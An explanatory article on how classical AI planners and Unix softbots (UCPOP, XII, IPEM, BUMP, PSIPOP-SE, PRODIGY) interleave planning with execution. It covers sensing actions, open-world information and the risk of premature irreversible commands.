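# Interleaving planning and execution in software agents that act before a complete plan exists

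## Why a software agent may have to act before its plan is complete

In automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program called a planner takes a description of a situation and a goal and works out a series of actions that leads from one to the other. In the textbook version, the planner finishes the plan before a robot or another program carries it out. Some agents instead execute a few steps of an unfinished plan, record the results, and continue planning with the new information. Researchers call this interleaving planning and execution. Agents usually do this because the planner cannot choose later steps without a fact that only an action can provide.

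Software agents often have to act before they can finish planning. For example, an agent asked to print every paper in a directory cannot write the print commands until it has the file names, and it has to run a command to get them. Listing the files is harmless, but other commands delete, rename or overwrite files, and running one of these before the plan is complete may make the rest of the plan impossible.

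### How a partial-order planner works

A planner needs a description of the current state, a goal, and a list of the available actions. A state is a set of facts. Each action has preconditions, which are the facts that must hold before it can run, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false.

Suppose a user wants a printed copy of the file draft.ps and also wants the file compressed, to save disk space. The file sits uncompressed in the directory /papers, and the command shell is in the user's home directory. Three Unix commands will do the job:

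| Command | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| `cd /papers` | none | the current directory is /papers |
| `lpr draft.ps` | the current directory is /papers; draft.ps is uncompressed | a printed copy exists |
| `compress draft.ps` | the current directory is /papers; draft.ps is uncompressed | draft.ps is compressed |

A planner could search forward from the current state, trying every command that can run, until it reaches a state in which both goals hold. But a real machine can run a great many commands, and few of them have anything to do with printing. Partial-order planners avoid much of this wasted search by working backwards from the goals. They search through plans instead of states, starting with an almost empty plan and repairing it until it has no flaws. Along the way, the plan is partial, meaning that it still has unmet goals, unresolved conflicts or unordered steps.

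The almost empty plan has two dummy steps. *Start* has the current state as its effects, and *finish* has the two goals as its preconditions. The planner picks an unmet goal, say the printed copy, and looks for an action whose effects include it. It adds `lpr` and records a causal link from `lpr` to *finish*. A causal link means that one step supplies a condition another step needs, and that no step may undo that condition in between. The preconditions of `lpr` now become unmet goals too. *Start* already supplies an uncompressed draft.ps, so the planner adds a second causal link from *start* to `lpr`. No step yet supplies the right directory, so the planner adds `cd /papers`. For the other goal, it adds `compress`, which can share the same `cd` and also takes its uncompressed file from *start*.

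Every condition now has a supplier, but the plan still has a flaw. `lpr` needs the file uncompressed, and no ordering constraint stops `compress` from running first. In planning terms, `compress` threatens the causal link from *start* to `lpr`. The planner can remove the threat by placing `compress` either before the link's supplier, *start*, or after its consumer, `lpr`. Nothing can come before *start*, so the planner orders `compress` after `lpr`, which completes the plan. If neither ordering had worked, it would have gone back and changed an earlier choice. The planner leaves the order of two steps open when they do not interfere.

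UCPOP, which Penberthy and Weld published in 1992, extends this scheme to actions whose effects occur only under certain conditions and to goals that cover every object of a kind, such as every file. It is sound, meaning that any plan it returns will work, and complete, meaning that it can find a plan whenever one exists. Both guarantees hold only if the description of the starting state is complete and correct, each action has a predictable result, and nothing except the agent changes the world.

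The printing task also shows a risk of early execution. An agent that ran `compress` as soon as the planner added it, before the planner had found the conflict with `lpr`, would have left a file that `lpr` could not print properly. The agent could undo this with `uncompress`, but it could not undo deleting the file with `rm`.

### Files that the planner has no record of

Researchers at the University of Washington applied planners of this family to live computer systems. Oren Etzioni launched the university's Internet Softbots project in the autumn of 1991, according to *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994). A softbot, short for software robot, is a program that pursues a user's goals by issuing commands to a software environment such as Unix or the Internet. *Intelligent Agents on the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1995) compares commands such as `ftp`, `lpr`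 and `mail` to a robot's wheels and arms, and commands such as `ls`, `finger` and `netfind` to its camera. Rodney was the first complete softbot. In *Building Softbots for UNIX*, a report they began to circulate in November 1992, Etzioni, Lesh and Segal describe it doing jobs such as compressing, at midnight, every file over 10 megabytes that nobody had modified for more than a week. By then they had encoded more than forty Unix commands as planning actions. A stronger planner, XII ("eXecution and Incomplete Information"), followed in 1994. These were research prototypes, and the Internet Softbot rarely ran for more than a few days without a reboot. *Heuristics for Planning in Domains with Unbounded, Incomplete Information* (Shaked and Weld, 2003) noted that activity in the area then died down until excitement about the Semantic Web, an effort to describe web content in a form that programs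 can interpret, renewed interest in software agents.

The first assumption behind UCPOP's guarantees does not hold in Unix. A classical planner makes the closed-world assumption, treating any fact missing from its description of the starting state as false. This is harmless in a toy world of three blocks on a table, where the programmer can list everything that is true, but no agent has a list of all the files on all the machines it can reach.

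The closed-world assumption fails most plainly on goals about "every" object. A planner such as UCPOP replaces the goal "print every file in /papers" with a separate goal for each file on record. Golden, Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *Omnipotence Without Omniscience*, give the example of a directory with two files, a.dvi and b.dvi, where the goal becomes "a.dvi is printed and b.dvi is printed". If only a.dvi is on record, a plan that prints that one file counts as a success under the closed-world assumption. If neither file is on record, the planner has no goals to meet, and its correct plan under the same assumption is to do nothing.

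Running `ls` would supply the missing file names, but it is hard to include in a plan that must be finished before execution. XII's library describes `ls` as having an effect on every file in the current directory, with placeholders for each file's name and path. Golden and colleagues write these placeholders with an exclamation mark and call them run-time variables, because their values exist only after the command has run. One `ls` step may therefore list no files or ten thousand, and the planner cannot write a step that names any of them until the output arrives.

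The softbots therefore used the open-world assumption, under which a fact missing from the agent's model is unknown. Rodney marked each statement as true, false or unknown. This represents the agent's knowledge accurately but makes requests harder to handle, because the agent can no longer conclude anything from a missing fact. Etzioni and Weld's 1994 article illustrates the difficulty with the request "Send the budget memos to Mitchell at CMU" (Carnegie Mellon University). A softbot that knows of one Mitchell at CMU cannot conclude that there are no others. It runs `finger mitchell@cmu.edu`, gets the full list, and asks the user to choose if there are several names. It also records that its list of Mitchells at CMU is now complete. The Washington group called this kind of record local closed-world information.

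Even an agent with an open-world model can hold outdated facts, because users log in and out and other people rename and delete files while it plans. XII's basic design allowed for missing information but assumed that the information it had was correct and that the world changed more slowly than the planner planned and acted.

### Planning for every case in advance

Acting early is only one response to missing facts. In contingent planning, a more cautious approach, the planner writes a branch for every possible observation before the agent acts, and the agent follows the branch that matches what it observes. Conformant planning uses no observations and looks for a single sequence of actions that works in every case.

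Bonet and Geffner (2000), in *Planning with Incomplete Information as Heuristic Search in Belief Space*, put the two on a common footing. They replace the single current state with a belief state *b*, the set of all states the agent might be in. An action *a* turns *b* into *b*ₐ, the set of states that could result from doing *a* in any member of *b*. A conformant plan is a sequence that ends in a set containing only goal states. Sensing adds a second operation: after an observation *o*, the agent discards every member of *b*ₐ that would have produced a different observation, which leaves a smaller set, *b*ₐᵒ. Since nobody can predict *o*, the plan needs a continuation for each possible value. If *c*(*a*) is the cost of an action, the lowest cost that a contingent plan can guarantee from *b* is

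*V*(*b*) = minₐ [ *c*(*a*) + maxₒ *V*(*b*ₐᵒ) ],

with *V* = 0 once every state in the set satisfies the goal. The planner picks the best action on the supposition that the worst observation follows.

Ten independent yes/no unknowns allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so a plan that checks all ten and writes out each outcome separately has 1,024 branches. That is an upper limit, because branches can sometimes rejoin. For example, if the unknowns are whether each of ten files is compressed, and the goal is to have them all uncompressed, the branches can rejoin after each file, and ten "if compressed, then uncompress" steps are enough. The number of branches stays high when the unknowns interact, so that the right response to the tenth answer depends on the other nine.

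Bonet and Geffner's model begins with a finite list of possible states, but an agent that logs in to an unfamiliar machine has no such list. For planning in a file system, this is a worse problem than the number of branches. Etzioni and colleagues illustrate it in their Rodney report by asking the reader to imagine planning the right series of `cd` and `ls` commands for a directory tree nobody has described. The planner cannot write the branch "if there is a subdirectory called thesis, enter it" for every name a subdirectory might have.

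The Unix shell would otherwise suit contingent planning well. *Conformant Graphplan* (Smith and Weld, 1998) recommends this approach when observing takes little effort and changing things takes a lot of effort or is dangerous. Running `ls` takes almost no effort, while running `rm` can delete important work. A contingent planner could check every branch for a bad outcome before the agent touched any file, which no interleaving agent can do.

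Conformant planning suits the opposite situation, where it is hard to check the current state but an action can achieve the goal whatever that state is. In Smith and Weld's example, testing whether a surgical instrument is sterile may be difficult, but sterilising it again is easy. Some Unix commands also work this way. For example, `chmod g+r *` makes every file in a directory readable by the user's group, and the agent doesn't need to know which files are there.

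To achieve this generality, Smith and Weld's planner builds a separate planning graph, a layered chart of what can be true after each round of actions, for every possible world. Ten yes/no unknowns would mean 1,024 graphs. The planner must also check each action in all of those worlds at once, because without sensing the agent cannot restrict an action to the world where it helps. Smith and Weld illustrate this with an old puzzle in which one of two packages contains a bomb, and dunking that package in a toilet disarms it. The conformant plan is to dunk both. If each dunk clogs the toilet and prevents another, no conformant plan exists. Conformant planning fails on many softbot requests for a simpler reason. The user wants information, such as the length of a file, and the agent cannot get it without sensing.

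### Looking first and planning afterwards

Etzioni and colleagues also considered letting Rodney guess. The planner would assume a convenient answer and replan if execution proved it wrong. They thought this reasonable for file permissions, where a wrong guess produces an error message and a second attempt. Guessing makes no sense for a request to find a file, because the location is what the user wants to know. They chose to have Rodney interleave planning with gathering information.

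Rodney's planner was a simplified version of SNLP, a partial-order planner that McAllester and Rosenblitt published in 1991. Its main addition was to decide, at the start of each round of planning, whether to execute one or more steps of the current partial plan. When a step succeeded, the program updated its model of the world, removed the step from the plan, and linked the goals the step had supported to the current state. If the step had revealed new objects, such as the files in an `ls` listing, the program treated them as alternatives to try in turn. When a step failed, or succeeded without giving the needed answer, the planner backtracked to the most recent choice that still had untried alternatives.

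Etzioni and Weld's 1995 article describes a longer task, in which XII fetched all of a researcher's technical reports that the user did not already have. XII first ran commands to locate the researcher's machine, then connected to see which reports were there, then checked which of them were already on the local disk. It planned the `ftp` transfers only after these steps, so it could plan for the actual set of reports without a branch for each possible set.

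Executing steps during planning saves planning effort but weakens the planner's formal guarantees. SNLP is sound and complete, but Etzioni and colleagues admit that adding execution "plays havoc with these formal properties". Running a step fixes its place in the order, even where the planner had good reason to leave the order open. New objects and changed facts also enter the search after it has begun. Backtracking in an ordinary planner uses only computing time, but once steps have been executed, it leaves their effects in place. When Rodney abandoned a line of planning, it could drop the remaining steps from its plan, but this did not undo the commands it had already run.

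### Finding something out and making it true

If an agent must run some steps before its plan is complete, the obvious precaution is to run only harmless ones early, so the planner needs a way to identify them. *An Approach to Planning with Incomplete Information* (Etzioni, Hanks and colleagues, 1992) introduced UWL, an action language for the softbots that provides a way to do this by dividing each action's effects into two kinds. A causal effect, labelled "cause", changes the world outside the agent, while an observational effect, labelled "observe", changes only the agent's information. For example, `wc`, the Unix command that counts the characters, words and lines in a file, has three effects, all observational. `compress` has causal effects, and one of them also destroys information, because the file's length becomes unknown after compression even if the agent had just measured it.

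UWL makes a corresponding distinction between goals. The planner may achieve a "satisfy" goal by any means, observational or causal. A "find-out" goal requires the planner to determine whether something is true without changing the answer. Etzioni and colleagues illustrate the need for find-out goals with a user who wants the file named core-dump deleted. If the planner starts with a satisfy goal that some file have that name, it can achieve the goal by renaming paper.tex to core-dump, and the agent will then delete the paper. With a find-out goal, the planner has to look for a file that already has the name, without renaming any files. A third kind of goal, "hands-off", forbids any change to a stated fact throughout the plan, and a user could apply it to protect every file from deletion.

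With these labels, a designer can state the precaution in one line: until the plan is complete, the agent may execute only actions whose effects are all labeled "observe". But observing has preconditions. XII's description of `ls` requires the shell to be in the right directory and the directory to be readable. Both conditions are "satisfy" goals, which the planner may meet by changing things. Moving to the directory takes a `cd`, which changes the state of the shell. Making the directory readable may take a `chmod`, which changes permissions that somebody else may have set on purpose. A strict reading of the rule forbids both, so the agent may never see the listing it needs to finish the plan. A looser reading allows changes that make an observation possible, but someone has to decide which changes are small enough.

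The rule "only look until the plan is ready" also relies on labels that programmers wrote by hand for each command. The agent can at least learn from a failed command that something in its model is wrong, but it gets no such warning when a command labeled "observe" alters a file. So we can judge each planner that acts on an unfinished plan by whether the rule can be enforced and whether an agent that obeys it can still finish its plan.

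## Rules for switching from planning to acting, from IPEM to PRODIGY

A planner that can execute part of an unfinished plan needs a rule for when to do so. Researchers tried several such rules from 1988 onwards, and a small Unix task shows how they differ. Suppose a user wants an agent to compress the file draft.ps and print whichever paper a colleague recommends. All the papers are in /papers, which is the shell's current directory. The recommendation is in a file called note in /mail, so the agent has to run `cd /mail` and then `cat note` to read it. If the note names draft.ps, the agent should print that file before compressing it, but the planner cannot detect this conflict until the agent has read the note.

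### Execution as one more repair to the plan

*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring* (Ambros-Ingerson and Steel, 1988) describes IPEM, a planner from the University of Essex that treats execution as one more way of repairing an unfinished plan. The paper traces the general idea to Earl Sacerdoti, who suggested in 1974 that a system could alternate between adding detail to a plan and executing some of its steps.

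An IPEM plan has the usual parts of a partial-order plan, but its *start* step holds a list of facts that the program updates continuously, so the plan always begins from the current state. IPEM makes the open-world assumption but assumes that every fact on the list is true.

The program works in a loop. It looks for flaws in the current plan, and a scheduler ranks them. The program then fixes the flaw at the top of the ranking, either by changing the plan or by executing an action, and checks the plan again against the latest facts. In their own runs, Ambros-Ingerson and Steel used this ranking:

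| Priority | Flaw | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A causal link relies on a fact that is no longer true | Remove the link, which leaves its condition unmet |
| 2 | The current state or an earlier step could supply a condition instead of its present supplier | Move the start of the causal link back to the earlier supplier |
| 3 | An executed action has finished, successfully or not | Remove the action and its causal links |
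| 4 | One step threatens another step's causal link | Reorder the steps |
| 5 | A precondition has no supplier | Link it to an existing step or add a new one |
| 6 | An action is too abstract to execute | Replace it with more detailed steps |
| 7 | An action is ready but has not run | Execute it |

Execution comes last, so with these settings IPEM does all the planning it can before it runs anything. It alternates between planning and execution only when something unexpected creates new flaws after execution has begun, or when planning stops for lack of information while an action is ready to run.

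In IPEM, an action is ready when it is specific enough to execute, its preconditions are all true now, the actions before it have been executed, and it has no unresolved conflict with another step. It must also wait if an earlier action is still running and might undo its effects. To execute an action, IPEM first orders it before all others that could have run at that point. IPEM then starts the action and keeps it in the plan as long as it has predicted effects still to come. Because a running action's effects are still predictions, like those of a future action, the planner can check both for conflicts in the same way. IPEM can also start a second action while the first is still running.

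Ambros-Ingerson and Steel illustrate planning that halts for lack of information with a dinner for a guest called Sandy. Sandy's taste in food is unknown, and it affects the choice of restaurant, what to wear and whether to make a reservation. A contingent plan would need a branch for every dish, and most branches would never be used. Guessing a dish, serving it and replanning if it was wrong could upset Sandy. IPEM instead represents the unknown dish with a special variable, which the planner may not replace with a specific dish until it has the answer. The scheduler puts on hold every fix that would require such a guess. Eventually the only flaw not on hold is the unexecuted action "ask Sandy", so IPEM executes it. Sandy likes fondue, and the planner then works out how to get some.

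IPEM could handle the colleague's note in the same way, but it would probably compress draft.ps before reading the note. `compress` requires the shell to be in /papers, which it already is, and IPEM tries to meet a precondition with an existing fact or step before adding a new step. Because `cd /mail` would move the shell out of /papers, IPEM orders `compress` first. IPEM registers a conflict only when two conditions must refer to the same object, so it finds none between `compress` and the printing step, whose file has not yet been identified. `compress` is therefore the only action ready to run. If the note then names draft.ps, IPEM can add an `uncompress` step, but it could not undo the action if the user had wanted the file deleted instead of compressed.

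IPEM's readiness conditions prevent an action from damaging the existing part of the plan, but they do not protect steps the planner has yet to work out. The same conditions apply to reading a file and to deleting one.

### How IPEM replans after surprises and failures

IPEM is better at coping with outside changes. Ambros-Ingerson and Steel demonstrate this with a robot that stacks blocks while a baby moves them around. The robot has to put block *a* on block *c*, and any block from group *u* on any block from group *r*. Its initial plan has two independent moves, *a* from *b* to *c* and *u*.2 from the table to *r*.1.

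Before the robot starts, the baby puts another block on *r*.1. The fact "*r*.1 is clear" disappears from the list, which leaves a causal link without support. IPEM removes the link and chooses *r*.2, which is still clear, as the destination, leaving the rest of the plan unchanged.

The baby then moves *a* onto *u*.2. This affects both planned moves, because *a* is no longer on *b* and *u*.2 now has a block on it. IPEM changes the starting point of the first move from *b* to *u*.2. It also orders the first move before the second, because taking *a* away will clear *u*.2.

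Finally the robot lifts *a*, bumps into other blocks and signals that it has given up. IPEM removes the failed action from the plan. Block *a* is not on *c*, so the goal is unmet again, and the planner adds two new steps to achieve it. IPEM also uses the part of the action that worked. Lifting *a* cleared *u*.2, so a second robot arm could have started moving *u*.2 before the first gave up.

Ambros-Ingerson and Steel caution that these repairs are seriously limited because they are local. IPEM deals with individual flaws and reconsiders its earlier choices only when it has no other repair to try. Execution makes this harder, because IPEM can backtrack normally only as far as the last action it executed. Beyond that point it has two options, neither of which undoes the actions already executed. It can skip over the executed action and revise an older choice, at the risk of abandoning an option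 that a recent unexpected event has made workable. It can also discard the plan and start again from the present state with the same goals, which Ambros-Ingerson and Steel find more appealing because it is simpler.

Ambros-Ingerson and Steel report that IPEM was reliable on many examples, in which the user could enter unexpected events at any stage, but they give no success rates. Other researchers nevertheless adopted the design. Golden and colleagues acknowledge that XII's way of interleaving planning and execution closely follows IPEM's.

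### Stopping to sense or planning elsewhere

A group at the University of Minnesota measured how often early execution goes wrong. Their planner, BUMP, adds a sensor step to the plan whenever it needs a missing fact, then plans for that step's preconditions. In 1990, Duane Olawsky and Maria Gini identified two rules for when a robot should start executing. In 1992, Krebsbach, Olawsky and Gini compared these rules experimentally in *Sensing and Deferral in Planning*.

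Under the Stop and Execute rule, BUMP stops planning as soon as it reaches a goal that depends on a sensor reading. The robot executes the sensor step and every step before it in the partial plan, and BUMP then continues planning with the result. Under Continue Elsewhere, BUMP sets the goal aside and works on the others. Execution starts only when BUMP has completed or set aside every goal, and it halts after each sensor step so that BUMP can return to a goal that was waiting for the reading. IPEM's treatment of the question to Sandy is a form of Continue Elsewhere.

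Stop and Execute therefore also runs the steps placed before the sensor step, and some of these may change the world, whether or not the sensor step depends on them. In the Unix task, once the planner has placed `compress` before `cd /mail`, the rule runs `compress`, `cd /mail` and `cat note` in that order. Krebsbach and colleagues note that even meeting the preconditions of a sensor step makes the robot more likely to do something too early.

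In the experiments, a simulated robot had to close and bolt three toolboxes called *s*, *t* and *u*. Each box had its own bolt, and each bolt needed a wrench of the right size. The robot knew where all the bolts and wrenches were, but it had to measure some bolts with a sensor before it could tell which wrench they needed. The most common mistake was to bolt a box shut and then discover that it contained the wrench, or the bolt, for a later job.

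The researchers tried all 27 ways of distributing three wrenches among three boxes, all six orders in which BUMP could take up the three goals, and all eight combinations of known and unknown bolt sizes. This makes 1,296 problems for each rule. A plan counted as a success only if the robot never had to undo a step that it had executed too early. In a separate set of runs, the robot could undo such steps and do them again later, and the researchers counted how many actions it took in total. Stop and Execute produced these results:

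| Unknown bolt sizes | Success rate, average over goal orders | Success rate, best goal order | Average number of actions when the robot could undo mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 20.5 |
| 1 | 75% | 100% | 23.8 |
| 2 | 54% | 63% | 27.2 |
| 3 | 37% | 37% | 30.8 |

With three unknown sizes, Stop and Execute succeeded for only 10 of the 27 wrench placements, no matter which goal BUMP worked on first. When the robot could undo its mistakes, it needed about 50% more actions than it did with complete information.

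With one unknown bolt size, BUMP succeeded every time if it started with the box whose bolt it had to measure, and 63% of the time if it left that box until later. If the robot measures the bolt before closing anything, BUMP can plan the rest of the job with all the facts. If BUMP starts with another box, the robot may bolt that box shut before taking the measurement. Krebsbach and colleagues conclude that most sensing should come as early as possible, but they add that this depends on the planner being able to tell which goals involve missing facts. This was easy in the toolbox problems because each goal had exactly one bolt.

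Continue Elsewhere did better than Stop and Execute with one unknown size, usually worse with two, and much worse with three, where its success rate fell to 22%. It can do better because BUMP plans further ahead before the robot moves, and so detects more conflicts while it can still reorder the steps. With several facts missing, however, BUMP must order many steps arbitrarily, and some of those choices make the robot close a box too early. The comparison also depends on goal order. With two unknown sizes and the most favourable order, Continue Elsewhere succeeded 67% of the time, slightly above the best result for Stop and Execute.

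These percentages do not predict how often a softbot would damage a user's files, because the researchers deliberately chose hard problems. For example, each bolt started in its own box, so the robot saw little of the room before it began closing boxes. The researchers also assumed the sensors were always right. The experiments do show that a system can sense exactly what it needs and still fail often because of the other steps it executes along the way.

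### Guessing a missing fact

BUMP could also avoid sensing by assuming a default value, such as the most likely size for a bolt. If the guess is right, BUMP can plan further before the robot moves, and the robot is less likely to close a box too early. If it is wrong, the robot will probably run into an error during execution.

Krebsbach and colleagues calculated how reliable a guess has to be to make it worthwhile. Let *q*ₖ be the best success rate that BUMP achieved with *k* unknown sizes, choosing the better rule and the best goal order in each case. The experiments gave *q*₀ = *q*₁ = 1, *q*₂ = 0.67 and *q*₃ = 0.37. Suppose that all three sizes are unknown, that the sensor is always right, and that a default value for one of the bolts is correct with probability *r*. If the robot measures all three bolts, it succeeds with probability *q*₃. If BUMP guesses one size and the robot measures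 the other two, the probability is *r* × *q*₂. Guessing is therefore the better choice when

*r* > *q*₃ / *q*₂ = 0.37 / 0.67 ≈ 0.55.

A guess that is right slightly more than half the time would therefore beat a perfect sensor. By the same reasoning, it is better to guess a second size as well if that guess is right at least 67% of the time. If the sensors are right only 80% of the time, the two thresholds fall to 44% and 54%.

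This result depends on how the researchers defined failure. The calculation gives a wrong guess and a premature action the same weight, even though their consequences may differ greatly. Rodney's guesses about file permissions risked only an error message, while a wrong guess about which file to delete destroys the wrong file. Krebsbach and colleagues also outline a version that compares costs, in which the robot can recover from a mistake by trying a default, a sensor or a human helper in turn. Because the calculation's complexity grows exponentially, they found it impractical for more than a very small number of unknowns and planned to look for rules of thumb instead.

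### Sensing everything before closing anything

Krebsbach and colleagues also tested a more cautious strategy, Sense Before Closing, in which the robot uses all its sensors before it closes any box. This kept the robot from closing boxes too early, but often made it travel much farther. In the worst case, it had to visit every box twice, once to measure the bolt and once to close the box.

Travel takes much less effort in a file system. In the Unix task, the agent has to return to /papers anyway to print the recommended paper, so it can leave `compress` until then without making an extra trip. An agent that works in a shell is usually better off running an additional `cd` than having to undo an action.

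However, the toolbox world made the strategy easy to follow. All the boxes were open at the start, so the robot could measure the bolts without closing or forcing open anything. BUMP could also identify at the start which bolts it might have to measure. A softbot may lack both advantages. It may have to change permissions before it can look, as with `ls`. It may also read a note with the instruction "print the paper on Anna's list" and then have to find another file, which it had no reason to look for when it began. The agent can still put off its changes until it has read everything, but it cannot schedule all the reading in advance.

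### Executing only when planning fails without it

IPEM executes any action that is ready once it has resolved more urgent flaws. Babaian's *Hypothetical Planning* proposes that a planner execute only when it cannot complete the plan without new information. She criticises XII and PUCCINI, another Washington planner, for treating execution as one nondeterministic choice among others, where the algorithm allows several options and the programmer decides how to search through them. Two faithful implementations of the same planner could therefore execute different actions at different times, which is a serious drawback when sensing is slow or expensive. The criticism applies less to IPEM as Ambros-Ingerson and Steel ran it, since their scheduler always put execution last, but another programmer could have ranked it differently.

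Babaian's planner, PSIPOP-SE, first looks for an ordinary plan based on its current knowledge. While searching, it also stores hypothetical plans, each of which relies on a sensing action to reveal that some goal is already true. If no ordinary plan works, PSIPOP-SE selects a hypothetical plan and suspends its remaining goals, because planning for them would waste time if the hypothesis were false. It then plans how to make the sensing action possible and executes the plan up to and including that action. Afterwards it updates its knowledge, restores the suspended goals and resumes planning.

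Two conditions determine when the planner may rely on a hypothesis. Let KW(*p*) mean that the agent knows whether *p* is true. The planner may connect a sensing action to a goal *p* only if the action will bring about KW(*p*) and KW(*p*) does not already hold. PSIPOP-SE checks the second condition when it makes the connection and again when it returns to the plan to execute it, because the agent may have learned whether *p* is true from an observation in the meantime. The agent therefore never runs a sensing action to learn something it can already work out.

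*A writer's collaborative assistant* (Babaian, Grosz and Shieber, 2002) describes Writer's Aid, a program that helps authors find papers and has the planner PSIPOP-SE at its core. Suppose Writer's Aid has to download a paper but has no location for it. The planner may hypothesise that the paper is on its author's homepage and, if it also lacks the address of the homepage, that a certain index lists that address. This plan has two levels of hypotheses. In Babaian's experiments, there were too many plans with up to two levels for the program to search through all at once. It succeeded when it started with plans that contained no hypotheses and raised the limit one level at a time.

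The rule prevents unnecessary sensing but not premature changes. In the Unix task, the outcome depends on which goal the planner works on first. If it starts with the printing, it suspends the compression and reads the note. If it starts with the compression, `compress` is already in the plan when the planner finds it needs the note. The agent may then run `compress` before `cat note`, as it would under Stop and Execute.

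A rule that avoids sensing can even lead to larger changes to the world. In one of Babaian's examples, an agent has to make sure that no fragile objects remain in a room. It looks inside, finds several objects, and can then either check which are fragile and remove only those, or remove everything. The second plan requires no further information, and PSIPOP-SE looks for plans of that kind first. Emptying the room may do no harm, but an agent that applied the same rule to the goal "no temporary files in this directory" could delete every file without checking which ones were temporary. To prevent this, the user would have to state that the other files must stay.

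This risk is small in Writer's Aid because the program mainly queries bibliographies and downloads papers, and downloading a paper leaves the original in place. Babaian left domains with irreversible actions for future research, along with whether the search for hypothetical plans is sound and complete.

### Leaving the decision to the user

In *User-Guided Interleaving of Planning and Execution* (1995), Stone and Veloso extended PRODIGY, a planner from Carnegie Mellon University, to ask the user for permission before each step. They argue that a planner should try very hard to make sure that a step will not interfere with later ones before executing it, but that it can rarely be certain. A person may know when it is safe to proceed, for example because they know which actions are reversible.

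PRODIGY suits this arrangement because it simulates actions as it plans, working out how each one would change its internal model of the world. Whenever it simulates a new step, the extended program asks the user whether to execute that step for real. If the user refuses, the step remains a simulation, and PRODIGY can still drop it. If the user agrees, the program records any new facts and no longer reconsiders the choices that led to the step. It also begins to consider actions that reverse the effects of earlier ones, which it would normally reject as pointless. Undoing a real step that turned out badly may be the only way to reach the goal, although Stone and Veloso keep this as a last resort.

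They demonstrate the method with an agent that loads luggage into containers for a flight. The first container has room for only one of three items, but the planner has no information about the luggage's size or weight, so it cannot predict when a container will be full. If the user lets the agent load the first item straight away, PRODIGY detects that the container is full and plans to put the other two items in the second container. If the user refuses, PRODIGY plans to load all three items into the first container, and execution fails at the second item.

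Here the agent learns that the container is full by loading it, an action that changes the world. The planner has no separate action for measuring the space, so a rule that allowed only sensing actions before the plan was complete would have forced the agent to finish the plan without this fact, and the plan would have failed. The user can make an exception because loading a suitcase into the wrong container is easy to correct.

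Other steps are harder to reverse. Stone and Veloso describe a driver who plans a route at night, when all the petrol stations are closed. While the planner is only simulating, it can follow one road to a dead end and then try another without using any fuel. If the driver has already set off down the first road, there may not be enough fuel to come back.

The method protects users only as far as they can foresee the consequences of executing a step. PRODIGY's prompts name the step that is ready to run, but not the goals that still have no plan. In the Unix task, the program would ask whether to execute `compress draft.ps`, and a user who has forgotten the unread note may see a harmless command and say yes. The program also assumes that its information about the results of execution is correct, partly on the grounds that the user can supply it. Stone and Veloso support their method with a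 few traces of a very simple task and did not test how well users make these decisions.

They hoped that the planner itself could eventually suggest when to execute steps, perhaps by learning from the user's past decisions. They also wanted early execution to save time, since an agent can act while the planner is still working. They proposed that an automatic version should execute a step if the planner will probably not need to backtrack over it, or if the step will provide information that the planner needs. Either reason would be enough, so the program could execute a step that it could not undo if the step also supplied a missing fact.

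## How XII explored the Unix file system while planning

The Washington group's XII planner, which extends UCPOP to an open world, decided for itself when to act instead of asking a user. *The XII Planner*, a web page about the project by Weld, Golden and Etzioni, describes a second difficulty of open worlds besides goals about "every" file. A planner with incomplete facts is likely to sense redundantly, because it cannot easily tell when another look would reveal nothing new. XII handles both difficulties with local closed-world information (LCW), the kind of record from which the softbot could tell that it had found every Mitchell at CMU.

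### Printing every file in /papers

Suppose the user wants a printed copy of every file in /papers, and the shell is in the user's home directory. XII cannot yet list a separate goal for each file, a list that planning researchers call the universal base. It therefore adds to the plan the goal of having complete information about the contents of /papers.

XII's library contains an action, LS, that achieves this goal by running `ls -a`. The planner adds LS to the plan and connects it to the new goal with a causal link. LS can run only when the shell is in the right directory, so the planner also adds `cd /papers`. It cannot plan the printing any further because it still has no file names. The agent executes `cd /papers` and `ls -a`.

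Suppose the listing contains a.dvi and b.dvi. XII adds both files to its model and records that the list is complete. It can now write the universal base, "a.dvi is printed and b.dvi is printed", and plan a print step for each file. The agent executes those steps once the planner has finished with them. If the directory were empty, the universal base would be empty too, and the agent would print nothing.

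In this example, the agent gathers all its information before it prints anything, because the planner cannot write the print steps until it has the file names. Golden and colleagues did not need a special rule to get this order. The agent would not have to wait for the listing to make a different change to a file it already knows about.

XII can also achieve some goals that cover every file in a directory without listing the files. For example, it can run `chmod g+r *` to make them all readable by their group. The planner connects this step to the goal with what Golden and colleagues call a ∀ link, after the logical symbol for "for all". A ∀ link needs more protection than an ordinary causal link because the set of files can grow. If another step moves a file that isn't group-readable into the directory after `chmod` has run, the goal no longer holds, even though the original files are still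 readable. XII can avoid this by reordering the steps or by adding a goal that the new file be either group-readable or outside the directory by the time the condition matters.

These links often make plans shorter, but they let the agent change files it has never seen. A user who has forgotten about a private file in the directory won't see it in a listing first. XII can also combine the two methods by dividing the objects in a goal into groups and treating each group differently. Golden and colleagues found that this could take a lot of computation, and they recommend rules to limit how often the planner tries it.

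### The LS operator, line by line

Planning researchers call the description of an action an operator. Golden and colleagues published the LS operator in full, and its parts have the following meanings:

| Part of the operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `(directory ?d) (path ?dp)` | The action needs a directory and that directory's path, which the planner must supply |
| `(satisfy (current.shell csh))` | The agent must be using the C shell, a program that interprets Unix commands |
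| `(satisfy (current.dir ?d))` | The shell must be in the directory |
| `(satisfy (protection ?d readable))` | The directory's permissions must allow reading |
| `(find-out (pathname ?d ?dp))` | The agent must know the directory's path |
| `forall ((file !f) :in (parent.dir $ ?d))` | The effects below apply to every file in the directory |
| `exists ((path !p) (name !n))` | Each of these files has a path and a name |
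| `(observe (parent.dir !f ?d))` | The agent learns that the file is in the directory |
| `(observe (pathname !f !p))` | The agent learns the file's path |
| `(observe (filename !f !n))` | The agent learns the file's name |
| `(execute-unix-command ("ls -a"))` | The program sends the text `ls -a` to the shell |
| `(sense-func (!f !n !p) (ls-sense ?dp))` | A function called `ls-sense` turns the shell's output into values for the file, its name and its path |

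LS counts as a sensing action because all three of its effects are labelled "observe". The path precondition has the stricter "find-out" label, so the planner cannot meet it by moving or renaming the directory. The other three preconditions are "satisfy" goals, so the agent may run `cd`, or even `chmod`, before LS.

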